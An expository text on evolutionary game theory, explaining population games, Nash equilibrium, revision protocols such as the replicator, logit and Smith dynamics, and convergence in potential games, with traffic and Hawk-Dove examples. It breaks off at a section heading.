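# Strategy revision in population games: when agents who respond to payoffs reach equilibrium and when they do not

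## Population games, Nash equilibrium and occasional revision

A population game is a model of a large group in which everyone picks one option from the same list, and the value of each option depends on how many others have picked it. In the standard example, commuters choose routes to work, and the length of each trip depends on how the other drivers are spread over the roads. A single driver has no noticeable effect on traffic, and drivers care only about how many others are on the road, not who they are. Economists, biologists, computer scientists and transport researchers all study these games. Much of their work concerns what happens over time when drivers, firms or animals occasionally switch from a worse option to a better one. In some games the population settles at a point where nobody could gain by switching. In others it circles that point forever, or moves so irregularly that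 nobody can predict it far ahead.

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten worked out the traffic version in 1956. In Sandholm's (2015) version, from *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, a road network consists of links, a route is a set of links, and the delay on each link rises with the share of drivers using it. A route's payoff is minus the total delay along it. Suppose there are two routes, and the delay on each rises linearly with its share of drivers. The first takes 10 minutes when empty and 40 when every driver uses it, and the second takes 20 when empty and 40 when full. If drivers split evenly, the first route takes 25 minutes and the second takes 30, so drivers on the second have a reason to move. Once 60% of drivers use the first route, both trips take 28 minutes and that reason disappears.

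The *population state* is the list of shares $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of the population using each strategy, which sum to 1. In the example it ends up at (0.6, 0.4). The game itself is a payoff function $F$, which gives the payoff $F_i(x)$ of every strategy $i$ at every state $x$. A state $x^*$ is a *Nash equilibrium* if every strategy in use earns the highest available payoff:

$$x_i^* > 0 \implies F_i(x^*) \ge F_j(x^*) \ \text{ for every strategy } j.$$

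In a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that nobody uses may have a lower payoff than the strategies in use. If payoffs are continuous in the state, at least one equilibrium exists, by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

Most research concentrates on the special case where agents meet in random pairs and play a two-player game. If a user of strategy $i$ gets $A_{ij}$ on meeting a user of $j$, then the expected payoff to $i$ is $F_i(x) = \sum_j A_{ij} x_j$, a linear function of the shares. Equilibria of such games often mix several strategies, but no agent has to randomize. For example, half the agents can always play one strategy while the other half always play another. Real traffic does not fit the linear case, because delays barely change until a road fills up and then rise steeply.

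### Why equilibrium is a demanding assumption

The existence of an equilibrium is no reason to expect drivers to be at it. The traditional argument for expecting equilibrium is that players work it out by thinking. According to Fudenberg and Levine's *The Theory of Learning in Games*, this requires the rules, the payoffs and the players' rationality to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. For commuters, the delay curve of every link in the network would have to be common knowledge. They would also have to foresee what thousands of strangers will do, because players at a Nash equilibrium hold "identical and exactly correct beliefs" about one another's choices (Fudenberg and Kreps, *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, 1992).

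Even common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee equilibrium play. When a game has several equilibria, rational players can each expect a different one and end up at none. *Learning and Equilibrium* makes this point and also reports that, in laboratory experiments, play after many rounds is often much closer to equilibrium than play in the first round. If people reached equilibrium by introspection, their first-round play should already be close to it. The improvement suggests that people who reach equilibrium do so through experience.

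Sandholm finds the direct assumption of equilibrium play least convincing in games where proving that an equilibrium exists requires a fixed-point theorem, because simple adjustment usually isn't guaranteed to reach equilibrium in those games. In the classes of games where simple adjustment provably leads to equilibrium, elementary methods are enough to prove that one exists. In some of these classes, for instance, every profitable switch increases the same function, and the point where that function is highest is an equilibrium.

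### Nash's second interpretation

John Nash explained equilibrium without assuming clever players in his 1950 doctoral thesis, but never published the account. The economist Jörgen Weibull quoted it at length in a seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). Nash called the usual reading, with one play of the game by fully informed players, "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". His alternative, the *mass-action interpretation*, assumes a large population for each position in the game, with one participant drawn at random from each population for each play. The participants need not know the structure of the game or reason in any complex way. They only "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages" of their strategies. Once they know which strategies have the highest payoffs, they will use only those,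 and a state in which everyone does so is by definition an equilibrium.

Nash assumed at the outset that "there is a stable average frequency" with which each population uses each strategy. He therefore showed that a population that has settled down and learned its payoffs must be at an equilibrium, but not that a population will settle down. Later theory sets out to fill this gap.

Weibull's own results at the seminar have the same conditional form. If agents can take up any strategy, used or unused, and on average drift towards some of the strategies that pay above the average, then every stationary state is a Nash equilibrium. Imitators cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses, so if they all play the same strategy they will keep playing it, however badly it pays. Weibull therefore needed stronger conditions for imitators. In their case, a state is a Nash equilibrium if it is dynamically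 stable, or if it is the limit of a path that began with every strategy in use. Neither result guarantees that a path converges or that a stable state exists.

Harold Kuhn, who was chairing, asked Nash why he had left the passage out of the published article, and Nash said he could not remember. The article appeared in a mathematics journal, and Kuhn suspected that an editor or reviewer had cut the passage. Biologists independently arrived at the same idea in the 1970s, with natural selection in place of learning.

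### Inertia and myopia

Modern models of adjusting populations assume that agents reconsider their strategy only occasionally (*inertia*) and that, when they do, they respond to current conditions without forecasting (*myopia*). Inertia is commonly modelled by giving each agent an alarm clock that rings at random times. When the clock rings, a revision protocol gives the probability that the agent switches to each other strategy, based on current payoffs and the population state. In a large population, the random switches average out, and a differential equation approximates how the state changes.

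Inertia, the assumption that agents revise their strategies only occasionally, is easiest to justify when an outside event prompts the choice. Kara and Martins (2021), in *Pairwise Comparison Evolutionary Dynamics with Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates*, describe firms that each run a machine with a part that wears out. Several manufacturers make the part, and the more reliable versions cost more. A firm reconsiders its supplier only when the part fails, and then it looks at current prices and failure rates and either buys the same part again or switches. In other settings, the justification is limited attention. Commuters, for example, have many other things to think about, and few compare routes every morning.

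Occasional revision and myopia each make the other a more reasonable assumption. Suppose drivers are again split evenly between the two routes, and one in a hundred reconsiders each morning. At most 0.5% of the population then moves to the first route, which lengthens the trip there by nine seconds, so today's travel times predict tomorrow's well and a forecast would add almost nothing. If instead all the drivers on the second route reconsidered on the same night, they could all switch to the first route the next morning, and the trip they had seen take 25 minutes would take 40. Myopia also makes occasional revision more reasonable. Myopic agents do not switch because of guesses about what everyone else is about to do, so conditions change gradually, and an agent who reconsiders only occasionally misses little.

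Matsui and Matsuyama (1995) kept inertia but dropped myopia. Their agents can rarely switch strategies but foresee the whole future path of play. The model therefore assumes that agents forecast this path correctly, even though equilibrium was hard to assume because it required correct forecasts.

### Three games

Three small games, all of them random matching in pairs, show most of what can happen.

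In *Coordination*, two agents who meet get 1 each if both use strategy 1, 2 each if both use strategy 2, and nothing if their strategies differ. When shares $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the population use the two strategies, their payoffs are $x_1$ and $2x_2$. The game has three equilibria: everyone uses strategy 1, everyone uses strategy 2, or two thirds use strategy 1 and one third use strategy 2, which gives both strategies a payoff of 2/3. The mixed equilibrium is unstable, because strategy 1 has the higher payoff and gains users when its share is slightly above two thirds, and loses them when its share is slightly below. A population that starts with 70% on strategy 1 therefore ends with everyone using it and earning 1, although everyone would earn 2 if all used strategy 2.

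In *Hawk-Dove*, a game from biology, two animals contest a resource. A Dove only displays, while a Hawk escalates. Two Doves share the resource, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight, each with an even chance of winning the resource or being injured. If the resource is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 4, a Hawk gets 2 against a Dove and −1 on average against another Hawk, while a Dove gets 1 against a Dove and nothing against a Hawk. With population shares $x_H$ and $x_D$, the average payoff is therefore $2x_D - x_H$ for Hawks and $x_D$ for Doves. The only equilibrium is half Hawks and half Doves, where both get 1/2. After a deviation, the population moves back toward this equilibrium. At 60% Hawks, for example, Hawks get 0.2 and Doves get 0.4, so the share of Doves rises. John Maynard Smith used such games to explain why so much animal fighting is ritual, as Sandholm recounts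 in *Evolutionary Game Theory*. The equilibrium mixture is an evolutionarily stable state because it resists invasion by small groups that behave differently.

In *Rock-Paper-Scissors* a win pays $w$, a loss costs $l$ and a tie pays 0, so that

$$F_R = w x_S - l x_P, \qquad F_P = w x_R - l x_S, \qquad F_S = w x_P - l x_R.$$

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win pays $w$ and a loss pays $-l$, the only equilibrium has one third of the population playing each strategy, whatever the positive values of $w$ and $l$. The game is called good if $w > l$, standard if $w = l$ and bad if $w < l$. Let $w = l = 1$ and start with 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors. Rock pays −0.1, Paper 0.3 and Scissors −0.2, so Paper grows. Once Paper is common enough, Scissors pays best, and once Scissors is common enough, Rock does. In a game with two strategies, comparing payoffs shows which way the population moves,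 because agents who leave one strategy must join the other. With three strategies, the direction also depends on how quickly agents leave Rock for Paper and whether they leave Scissors at the same time. Whether the population spirals in to the equilibrium therefore depends on the revision protocol as well as on the payoffs.

### What counts as reaching equilibrium

"Play reaches equilibrium" can mean several things, and theorems that sound alike often differ on this point.

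In the strongest sense, reaching equilibrium means *global convergence*: the state approaches the set of equilibria from every starting point, or from all but a negligible set of them. *Local stability* is weaker. An equilibrium is stable if paths that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. In Coordination, both uniform states are asymptotically stable and the two-thirds split is unstable, so where play ends depends on where it began. An equilibrium can also be stable without being asymptotically stable. This happens in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors under the replicator dynamic, in which agents copy others with higher payoffs in proportion to the payoff difference. The state moves around the equilibrium on a closed loop determined by the starting point, and a small shock moves it to a neighbouring loop, where it remains.

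A *limit cycle* is also a closed loop, but other paths approach it and keep circling. Bad Rock-Paper-Scissors with $w = 1$ and $l = 2$ has a limit cycle under four of the five protocols that Sandholm compares. The equilibrium is still in the middle, but play moves away from it.

Play that never settles can still have a steady *time average*, the state averaged over a long stretch of play, and many convergence theorems concern only this average. The reasoning for the replicator dynamic is short. Under it the logarithm of the ratio $x_i/x_j$ changes at the rate $F_i - F_j$. Averaged over a period of length $T$,

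$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\ln\frac{x_i(T)}{x_j(T)} - \ln\frac{x_i(0)}{x_j(0)}\right] = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \big(F_i(x(t)) - F_j(x(t))\big)\,dt.$$

If no share ever gets close to zero, the bracket stays bounded and the left side vanishes as $T$ grows, so all strategies earn the same average payoff in the long run. When payoffs are linear in the state, the average payoff is also the payoff at the average state, so the average state is a Nash equilibrium. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) gives the example of Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Play cycles, and its average converges to the equilibrium. The argument does not require regular motion, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) applies it to a game with chaotic play, whose average still converges exactly to the equilibrium.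 *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) notes more generally that the average may converge whether play itself converges, keeps returning to where it was, or moves outward.

Both conditions matter. When the state keeps getting closer to the edge, where some strategies almost vanish, the bracket becomes unbounded. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) cites Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer's finding that in some games even the time average of the replicator dynamic ends up cycling around a polygon.

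Agents can also do worse than at equilibrium even when their average play is the equilibrium. Suppose that the drivers alternate between two patterns, with all of them taking the first route one morning and only 20% taking it the next. The time average is (0.6, 0.4), which is the equilibrium, and each route's travel time averages 28 minutes over the days, as it does at equilibrium. But the drivers spend 36 minutes on average, because most of them are on the crowded route each day. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction between averages and "day-to-day behavior" for a wide class of learning rules in two-player games.

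The weakest meaning of "reaching equilibrium" is that play visits the neighbourhood of an equilibrium again and again. This can tell us very little about a finite population, because if agents always have some chance of switching to any strategy, the population will pass through every possible state infinitely often, given unlimited time. The share of time spent near equilibrium is more informative. The differential equation tracks the population closely only over a fixed span of time, and the match improves as the population grows. Around a stable rest point of the equation, the population keeps fluctuating because individuals go on switching and the switches only roughly cancel. Sandholm (2018), in *Minicourse on Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives the size of these fluctuations as of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ agents, which is about 3% of the population for a thousand agents and 1% for ten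 thousand. In Coordination, a finite population whose agents can always switch to any strategy eventually leaves whichever uniform state it is in and later comes back, so over a long enough time we can predict only how it divides its time between the two.

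## Five revision protocols and the equations they produce

To turn a revision protocol into an equation for the whole population, we count the agents who join each strategy over a short time and subtract those who leave. Suppose each of $N$ agents has a random alarm clock that rings $R$ times per unit of time on average, independently of the others. A protocol is a set of switch rates $\rho_{ij}$, one for each pair of strategies, which may depend on current payoffs and on the population state. When the clock of an agent using strategy $i$ rings, the agent switches to strategy $j$ with probability $\rho_{ij}/R$ and otherwise keeps strategy $i$. $R$ must be large enough that these probabilities never add up to more than 1.

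Over a short time $dt$, about $NR\,dt$ clocks ring. A share $x_i$ of them belongs to users of strategy $i$, so about $N x_i R\,dt$ of those users reconsider, and $N x_i \rho_{ij}\,dt$ of them move to $j$. The clock rate $R$ has cancelled. Each switch changes a share by $1/N$, so the expected change in the share of strategy $i$, per unit of time, is

$$\dot x_i = \underbrace{\sum_j x_j \rho_{ji}}_{\text{inflow}} - \underbrace{x_i \sum_j \rho_{ij}}_{\text{outflow}}.$$

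This is the *mean dynamic*. The shares keep summing to 1 because everyone who leaves one strategy joins another, and no share can fall below zero because a strategy without users has no outflow. If the switch rates are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the state changes the rates by at most a fixed multiple of it, each starting point has exactly one path forward.

In a Hawk-Dove game with 1,000 agents, 200 of them Hawks, Hawks earn 1.4, Doves earn 0.8, and the average is 0.92. Each agent reconsiders its strategy once per unit of time on average by looking at one randomly chosen other agent. If that agent's strategy pays more, the reviser copies it with a probability equal to the payoff difference. A reconsidering Dove meets a Hawk with probability 0.2 and then copies it with probability 0.6, so it switches with probability 0.12. In a tenth of a time unit, about 80 of the 800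 Doves reconsider and about 9.6 of them become Hawks. No Hawk switches, because Doves earn less. The share of Hawks therefore grows at a rate of 0.096 per unit of time.

### How closely a population follows its equation

The actual number of new Hawks in that tenth of a unit will rarely be exactly 9.6. It varies with a standard deviation of about 3, which is a third of the expected change. With a million agents the expected number is 9,600 and the standard deviation about 100, or 1%. Kurtz, in *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump Markov processes* (1970), proved the general result behind this. Write $X^N_t$ for the state of a population of $N$ agents at time $t$ and $x_t$ for the path of the mean dynamic, and let the starting states agree in the limit. Then for every time span $T$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$,

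$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P\Big(\sup_{0 \le t \le T} |X^N_t - x_t| < \varepsilon\Big) = 1.$$

If the population is large enough, its state stays within $\varepsilon$ of the path at every moment up to $T$, with probability as close to 1 as desired. This is because many agents reconsider their strategies during a short interval while the state barely changes. They all face nearly the same probabilities, so the randomness in their individual choices averages out.

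Benaïm and Weibull (2003) showed in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* that, in a large population of $N$ agents, the probability that some strategy's share departs from the equation's path by $\varepsilon$ or more before time $T$ is at most a constant times $e^{-c\varepsilon^2 N}$, with $c$ a positive constant. Halving the error at the same level of confidence therefore requires four times as many agents. Grassi (2026), in *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games*, applied Kurtz's theorem to a richer model, in which each player also has an individual state such as a balance of tokens. In his simulations the gap between the population and the equation shrank like $1/\sqrt N$, the rate implied by Benaïm and Weibull's bound.

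The averaging works only if each agent's luck is independent of the others'. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, describe shocks that hit everyone using a strategy at once, such as an unusually hard winter for squirrels that stored few nuts or an unexpected jam for all the drivers on one road. Adding more agents does not reduce this noise, so the mean dynamic needs a random term. If the shocks are strong enough, imitators may keep using a strategy whose expected payoff is lower than another's at every state.

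Kurtz's theorem also does not extend to unlimited time, since a finite population whose agents can always make any switch eventually visits every state. Under imitation the approximation fails for a different reason, because a strategy that loses its last user never returns. Suppose Hawk-Dove agents copy a random other agent whenever they are dissatisfied with their own payoff, regardless of what the other agent earns. The mean dynamic leads to half Hawks and half Doves from any mixed starting state, but the agents keep switching in both directions. Benaïm and Weibull show that under rules of this sort, a finite population permanently settles on a single strategy with probability one. If that strategy is Hawk, everyone earns −1.

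Benaïm and Weibull also show that the population stays near a stable rest point for a time that grows at least exponentially with its size, so this ending may have little practical relevance for large populations, but it comes quickly in small ones. *Analysis of these models*, a chapter of an online textbook on agent-based modelling, follows 100 agents in the Coordination game who start evenly split. They each play once, compare results with a random agent and copy anyone who did better. After 500 revisions, five per agent, there is a 6.7% chance that all of them use the better strategy and can never leave it.

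Benaïm and Weibull prove that the equation still helps describe the long run, when a large population spends almost all its time near the states to which the equation's paths keep returning, including rest points and closed loops. They let time go to infinity before population size, whereas Kurtz's theorem fixes the time span and then lets the population grow. The order of the two limits matters a good deal when rare mistakes select among several equilibria.

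### Five rules for a revising agent

*An Introduction to ABED* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2018), a guide to simulation software, divides any revision into three steps: the agent picks candidate strategies, finds out their payoffs, and chooses among them. In the five standard protocols below, agents know a strategy's expected payoff at the current state. Agents who instead judge a strategy by trying it once or twice can behave quite differently.

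**Pairwise imitation.** The agent from the example above copies a better-paid agent with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. With $[a]_+$ meaning $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the switch rate is $\rho_{ij} = x_j[F_j - F_i]_+$. The factor $x_j$ is the chance of observing a user of $j$. Flows between $i$ and $j$ are then proportional to $x_i x_j$ in both directions, so in the subtraction the brackets combine into a plain difference:

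$$\dot x_i = \sum_j x_i x_j (F_i - F_j) = x_i\,(F_i - \bar F),$$

where $\bar F$ is the average payoff in the population. This is the *replicator dynamic*, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of natural selection. A strategy's percentage growth rate equals its payoff minus the average. The imitator needs to know two payoffs, its own and that of the agent it observes.

Imitators can produce the replicator dynamic with less information. Agents can look only at their own payoff and copy someone at random when dissatisfied, if the chance of copying falls linearly with their payoff. They can also look only at the payoff of the person they might copy. *Agent-based models vs ODE models*, from the same online textbook, lists six individual rules that lead to this equation, three of which use the payoff from a single encounter. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024)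 notes that agents following these rules can still behave differently. In some majority-vote games, all strategies have the same average payoff, so agents who compare averages never switch, while agents who compare the payoffs they actually got keep switching.

**Best response.** The agent switches to whichever strategy currently pays most. Every revising agent picks a best strategy whatever it used before, so the state heads straight towards the point where everyone uses that strategy:

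$$\dot x = b - x, \qquad b \text{ a best response to } x.$$

Gilboa and Matsui proposed this dynamic in 1991. The agent must know exactly which strategy is best. In Hawk-Dove, every reviser becomes a Hawk when 49.9% of agents are Hawks and a Dove when 50.1% are. Because of such jumps, the equation can have several solutions from one starting point. From the two-thirds split in Coordination, the population may stay, leave at once for either uniform state, or wait a while and then leave. Roth and Sandholm have since extended Kurtz's theorem to cover this case.

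**Logit.** The agent usually picks a good strategy but sometimes errs, and errs less when the stakes are larger. The probability of choosing strategy $i$ is proportional to $e^{F_i/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the noise level, which gives

$$\dot x_i = \frac{e^{F_i/\eta}}{\sum_k e^{F_k/\eta}} - x_i.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ and payoffs of 1.4 and 0.8, the odds in favour of Hawk are $e^{0.6/0.5}$, or about 3.3 to 1. As the noise goes to zero the rule approaches best response, and with very large noise agents choose almost at random. The same formula describes agents who add a random personal taste to each payoff and then choose the highest total, if the tastes follow the double exponential distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Logit agents need a rough idea of the payoffs to all strategies. They sometimes switch to a strategy that pays less, as subjects in laboratory experiments do.

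**Excess payoff.** The agent picks a strategy from the list and compares its payoff with the population average, switching at a rate equal to the excess, $\rho_{ij} = [F_j - \bar F]_+$. The result is the *Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic*, or BNN:

$$\dot x_i = [F_i - \bar F]_+ - x_i \sum_j [F_j - \bar F]_+.$$

Brown and von Neumann used the BNN dynamic in 1950, and in 1951 Nash used a version with discrete steps to prove that equilibria exist. According to Sandholm, game theorists then forgot it for some forty years. The protocol is hard to follow because agents need to know the average payoff in the population. A driver can find out how long one other route takes, but can hardly learn the average trip time of everyone in the city unless a planner announces it. A BNN agent also ignores its own payoff, so it may leave a very good strategy for one that is merely above average.

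**Pairwise comparison.** The agent picks a strategy from the list, compares its payoff with that of its current strategy, and switches at a rate equal to the gain, $\rho_{ij} = [F_j - F_i]_+$. The equation is the *Smith dynamic*, after M. J. Smith, who introduced it in 1984 for drivers adjusting their routes:

$$\dot x_i = \sum_j x_j [F_i - F_j]_+ - x_i \sum_j [F_j - F_i]_+.$$

Smith's protocol differs from pairwise imitation only in how the agent finds a candidate strategy. An imitating driver hears about a route from a colleague, while Smith's driver finds it on a map, so the chance of considering a route doesn't depend on how many others use it. The inflow to a strategy from each other strategy is proportional to that other strategy's share, while the outflow is proportional to the strategy's own share, so the brackets no longer combine into a payoff difference. The agent again needs to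 know only two payoffs, its own and the candidate's.

In Hawk-Dove, these switch rates never exceed 1, so all five rules can use clocks that ring once per unit of time, and their speeds can be compared directly. The population in the table is 20% Hawks, except in the last column, where there are no Hawks. There, a Hawk would earn 2 and Doves earn 1.

| Protocol | What the agent must know | Chance that a revising Dove becomes a Hawk (20% Hawks) | Growth rate of the Hawk share (20% Hawks) | Growth rate with no Hawks |
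|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise imitation (replicator) | Own payoff and that of one observed agent | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Best response | Exactly which strategy pays best | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Logit, noise 0.5 | Roughly what every strategy pays | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Excess payoff (BNN) | A candidate's payoff and the population average | 0.48 | 0.384 | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison (Smith) | Own payoff and a candidate's | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1 |

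Logit is the only protocol here under which some Hawks switch to Dove. A revising Hawk does so with probability 0.23, so the Hawk share grows at rate $0.8 \times 0.77 - 0.2 \times 0.23$, or about 0.57. In the other rows, the growth rate is 0.8 times a revising Dove's probability of switching.

The speeds should not be taken too literally. If all payoffs were ten times as large, the replicator, Smith and BNN dynamics would run ten times as fast, best response would not change, and logit would come closer to best response. Modellers often divide payoff differences by the range of possible payoffs to keep the probabilities below 1. *Mean Dynamics*, also from the online textbook, does this for pairwise imitation and pairwise comparison. In Hawk-Dove the payoffs range from −1 to 2, so this would cut the replicator rate from 0.096 to 0.032, and the population would follow the same path more slowly.

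With three strategies, the protocols also move the population in different directions. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors at 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors, the payoffs are −0.1 for Rock, 0.3 for Paper and −0.2 for Scissors. Rock shrinks and Paper grows under all five protocols. Rock loses 1.25 agents for every one that Scissors loses under replicator, 1.5 under Smith and 2.5 under best response. BNN moves the population in the same direction as best response here, because only Paper has an above-average payoff, but at 0.3 times the speed. Under logit with noise 0.5, Scissors has the lowest payoff but still grows at a rate of 0.002, because 20.2% of revising agents choose it by mistake and only 20% were using it.

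### Positive correlation and Nash stationarity

Nobody knows exactly which rule people use, so theorists look for conditions that many rules share. Sandholm builds most of his convergence results on two. *Positive correlation* requires that, whenever the state moves,

$$\sum_i F_i(x)\,\dot x_i > 0.$$

The growth rates sum to zero, so this sum is positive exactly when growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated across strategies, with each strategy counted equally. With two strategies, the condition means that the one with the higher payoff grows. With more strategies it is quite weak, since one with a low payoff may gain users as long as the overall correlation is positive.

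For four of the protocols a short calculation settles the matter, and the sum becomes

- replicator: $\sum_i x_i (F_i - \bar F)^2$, the variance of payoffs among the agents;
- Smith: $\sum_{i,j} x_i [F_j - F_i]_+^2$;
- BNN: $\sum_i [F_i - \bar F]_+^2$;
- best response: the highest payoff minus the average payoff.

At 20% Hawks these come to 0.0576, 0.288, 0.2304 and 0.48. None of the four can be negative, and each is zero only where the dynamic can rest. The Smith formula has the simplest explanation: agents switch at a rate equal to their gain, so the contribution of each switch is the gain times itself. (For best response, which allows several directions of motion at some states, the condition needs a slightly adapted wording.)

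*Nash stationarity* requires the rest points of the dynamic to be exactly the Nash equilibria of the game. Positive correlation implies half of this, that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. At a Nash equilibrium every strategy in use already earns the highest payoff, so shifting agents between strategies cannot make $\sum_i F_i \dot x_i$ positive, and a dynamic with positive correlation must be at rest. Individual agents may keep switching, as long as the switches cancel on average.

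The other half requires that the population move whenever someone could do better. Under the Smith dynamic, the best strategy at any state loses no users and gains them from every worse strategy in use, so the population stops moving only when every strategy in use is a best one. BNN and best response also meet the requirement, because at any state that is not a Nash equilibrium the best payoff exceeds the average.

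Sandholm prefers pairwise comparison as a foundation for Nash equilibrium because the rule meets both conditions, responds smoothly to payoffs and requires little of the agents. Best response and BNN also meet both conditions, but they require agents to have more information. His argument is about which rules simple agents could plausibly follow and doesn't establish which ones people actually use.

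### Imitators and unused strategies

Pairwise imitation satisfies positive correlation but not Nash stationarity. If everybody is a Dove, a Hawk would earn 2 while each Dove earns 1, but nobody switches because there is no Hawk to copy. Under imitation, a population stays at any state that would be an equilibrium if the unused strategies did not exist.

Weibull showed that these false equilibria are not stable, and that no path that starts with every strategy in use converges to one. Yet escape can be slow, because imitators rarely meet the first users of a better strategy. The replicator dynamic takes 4.9 time units to raise the share of Hawks from one in a thousand to 10%, and 11.9 units from one in a million. The Smith dynamic, with the same clocks, takes about 0.12 units from either start.

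Sandholm's solution is to let imitators occasionally consider unused strategies. If an agent puts weight 0.95 on pairwise imitation and 0.05 on pairwise comparison, its switch rates are the weighted sum of the two sets of rates. The mean dynamic is linear in the switch rates, so it is also a weighted sum. When there are no Hawks, the Hawk share now grows at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0 and reaches 10% after about 1.3 time units. At 20% Hawks, it grows at 0.115, close to the 0.096 under pure imitation.

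The hybrid satisfies both conditions at any positive weight on pairwise comparison. At a state that is not a Nash equilibrium, the pairwise-comparison part contributes a positive amount to $\sum_i F_i \dot x_i$ and the imitation part cannot contribute a negative one. The total is positive, so the state must be moving. Pure imitation can have rest points that are not Nash equilibria, and adding even a little pairwise comparison removes them.

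### Where logit rests

Logit satisfies neither condition exactly. In the earlier example, the two routes to work both take 28 minutes when 60% of drivers use the first. If drivers revise by logit, a driver who reconsiders at that point chooses each route with probability one half, because the travel times are equal. The share on the first route therefore falls below 60%, and the population leaves a Nash equilibrium.

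With a noise level of 2 minutes, the share settles at about 58.6%. The first route then takes 0.7 minutes less than the second, and drivers who switch for the sake of that advantage just balance those who switch by mistake. Such a rest point is a *logit equilibrium*, a state at which

$$F_i(x) - \eta \ln x_i \quad \text{is the same for every strategy } i.$$

The term $-\eta \ln x_i$ works like a bonus for rarely used strategies, since mistakes make them more common than their payoffs alone would. Logit satisfies a version of positive correlation in which these adjusted payoffs replace the true ones. Experimental economists study equilibria of this type, with logit or other noise, as quantal response equilibria. In Hawk-Dove the logit equilibrium is half Hawks and half Doves, like the Nash equilibrium, but only because the two strategies have equal payoffs when the population is evenly split.

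When the noise is small, logit equilibria lie close to Nash equilibria. With more noise, some Nash equilibria may have no logit counterpart. In Coordination, where strategy 2 is the better one to agree on, the three Nash equilibria have 0%, 33% and 100% of agents using strategy 2. At a noise level of 0.2 there are three logit equilibria, at about 0.7%, 27% and almost 100%. At 0.5 there is only one, at 98%. A population that starts with everyone on strategy 1 then moves to the better convention because enough agents make mistakes, whereas best-responding agents would stay on strategy 1 forever.

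## Games in which convergence to equilibrium is proved

Most convergence proofs for population games show that some quantity, which depends only on the population state, keeps moving in one direction along every path until the state comes to rest. Such a quantity is called a *Lyapunov function*. It rules out cycles, because a population that returned to its starting state would also return the quantity to its starting value, which is impossible if the quantity rose all the way round. It rules out chaos for a similar reason, because chaotic paths keep coming back close to states they have already visited. Since the population shares are bounded and the quantity is continuous, it can't rise without limit. It levels off, and any state that the path approaches again and again must be a rest point.

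The hard part of proving convergence is finding a Lyapunov function. In some games it can be derived from the payoffs, and the same function then works for a very large family of revision protocols. In other games it has to be constructed from the protocol, and a different protocol may need a different function or have none.

### Potential games

In a potential game, one function $f$ of the population state contains all the information about incentives: its partial derivatives are the payoffs,

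$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = F_i(x) \quad \text{for every strategy } i.$$

If a few agents move from strategy $i$ to strategy $j$, the potential changes in proportion to $F_j - F_i$, so it rises exactly when the switch pays. The convergence proof takes two lines. By the chain rule, and then by positive correlation,

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\dot x_i = \sum_i F_i(x)\,\dot x_i > 0 \quad \text{whenever the state moves.}$$

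The only property of the protocol that the proof uses is positive correlation. Sandholm concludes that in a potential game, under any Lipschitz continuous dynamic with this property, every path approaches the set of rest points. If the dynamic also satisfies Nash stationarity, every path approaches the set of Nash equilibria, and if these equilibria are isolated, each path converges to one of them. The same theorem holds for the best response dynamic with small technical changes. The logit dynamic increases an adjusted potential, $f(x) - \eta\sum_i x_i \ln x_i$, and so converges to logit equilibria.

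With smooth payoffs, a game has a potential if $\partial F_i/\partial x_j = \partial F_j/\partial x_i$ for all pairs of strategies. In traffic, this means that an extra driver on route 1 slows down the drivers on route 2 by as much as an extra driver on route 2 slows down those on route 1. Congestion games satisfy this condition because two routes affect each other only through the links they share, and an extra car on a shared link delays everyone there equally. Random matching games also satisfy it if the two agents who meet always get the same payoff, as in Coordination. The potential is then half the average payoff, so under any dynamic with positive correlation, the average payoff rises as the population state changes. Games with two strategies always have a potential in a slightly weaker sense, since one can integrate the payoff difference along the line of states.

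The potential also shows which equilibria a population can settle at. The Nash equilibria are the states at which no small shift of agents raises $f$ to first order, including peaks and the bottoms of valleys. In Coordination, $f = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + 2x_2^2)$. It is 0.5 when everyone uses strategy 1, 1 when everyone uses strategy 2, and only 0.33 at the equilibrium with two thirds on strategy 1. The population that started with 70% on strategy 1 climbed to the lower peak, so everyone ended up using strategy 1. Sandholm proves more generally that, under positive correlation and Nash stationarity, a state is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a local maximum of the potential and no other equilibria lie arbitrarily close to it. If the potential is concave, as it is when road delays rise with traffic, only its global maxima are equilibria, and the population approaches them from any starting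 point.

Imitation dynamics lack Nash stationarity, so the theorem guarantees only that they reach a rest point, which need not be a Nash equilibrium. But if every strategy is in use at the start, their paths cannot converge to a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, so they still reach a Nash equilibrium when the rest points are isolated. *On imitation dynamics in potential population games* (2017) proves global convergence in potential games for a wider class of imitation rules than the usual one.

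### Two roads

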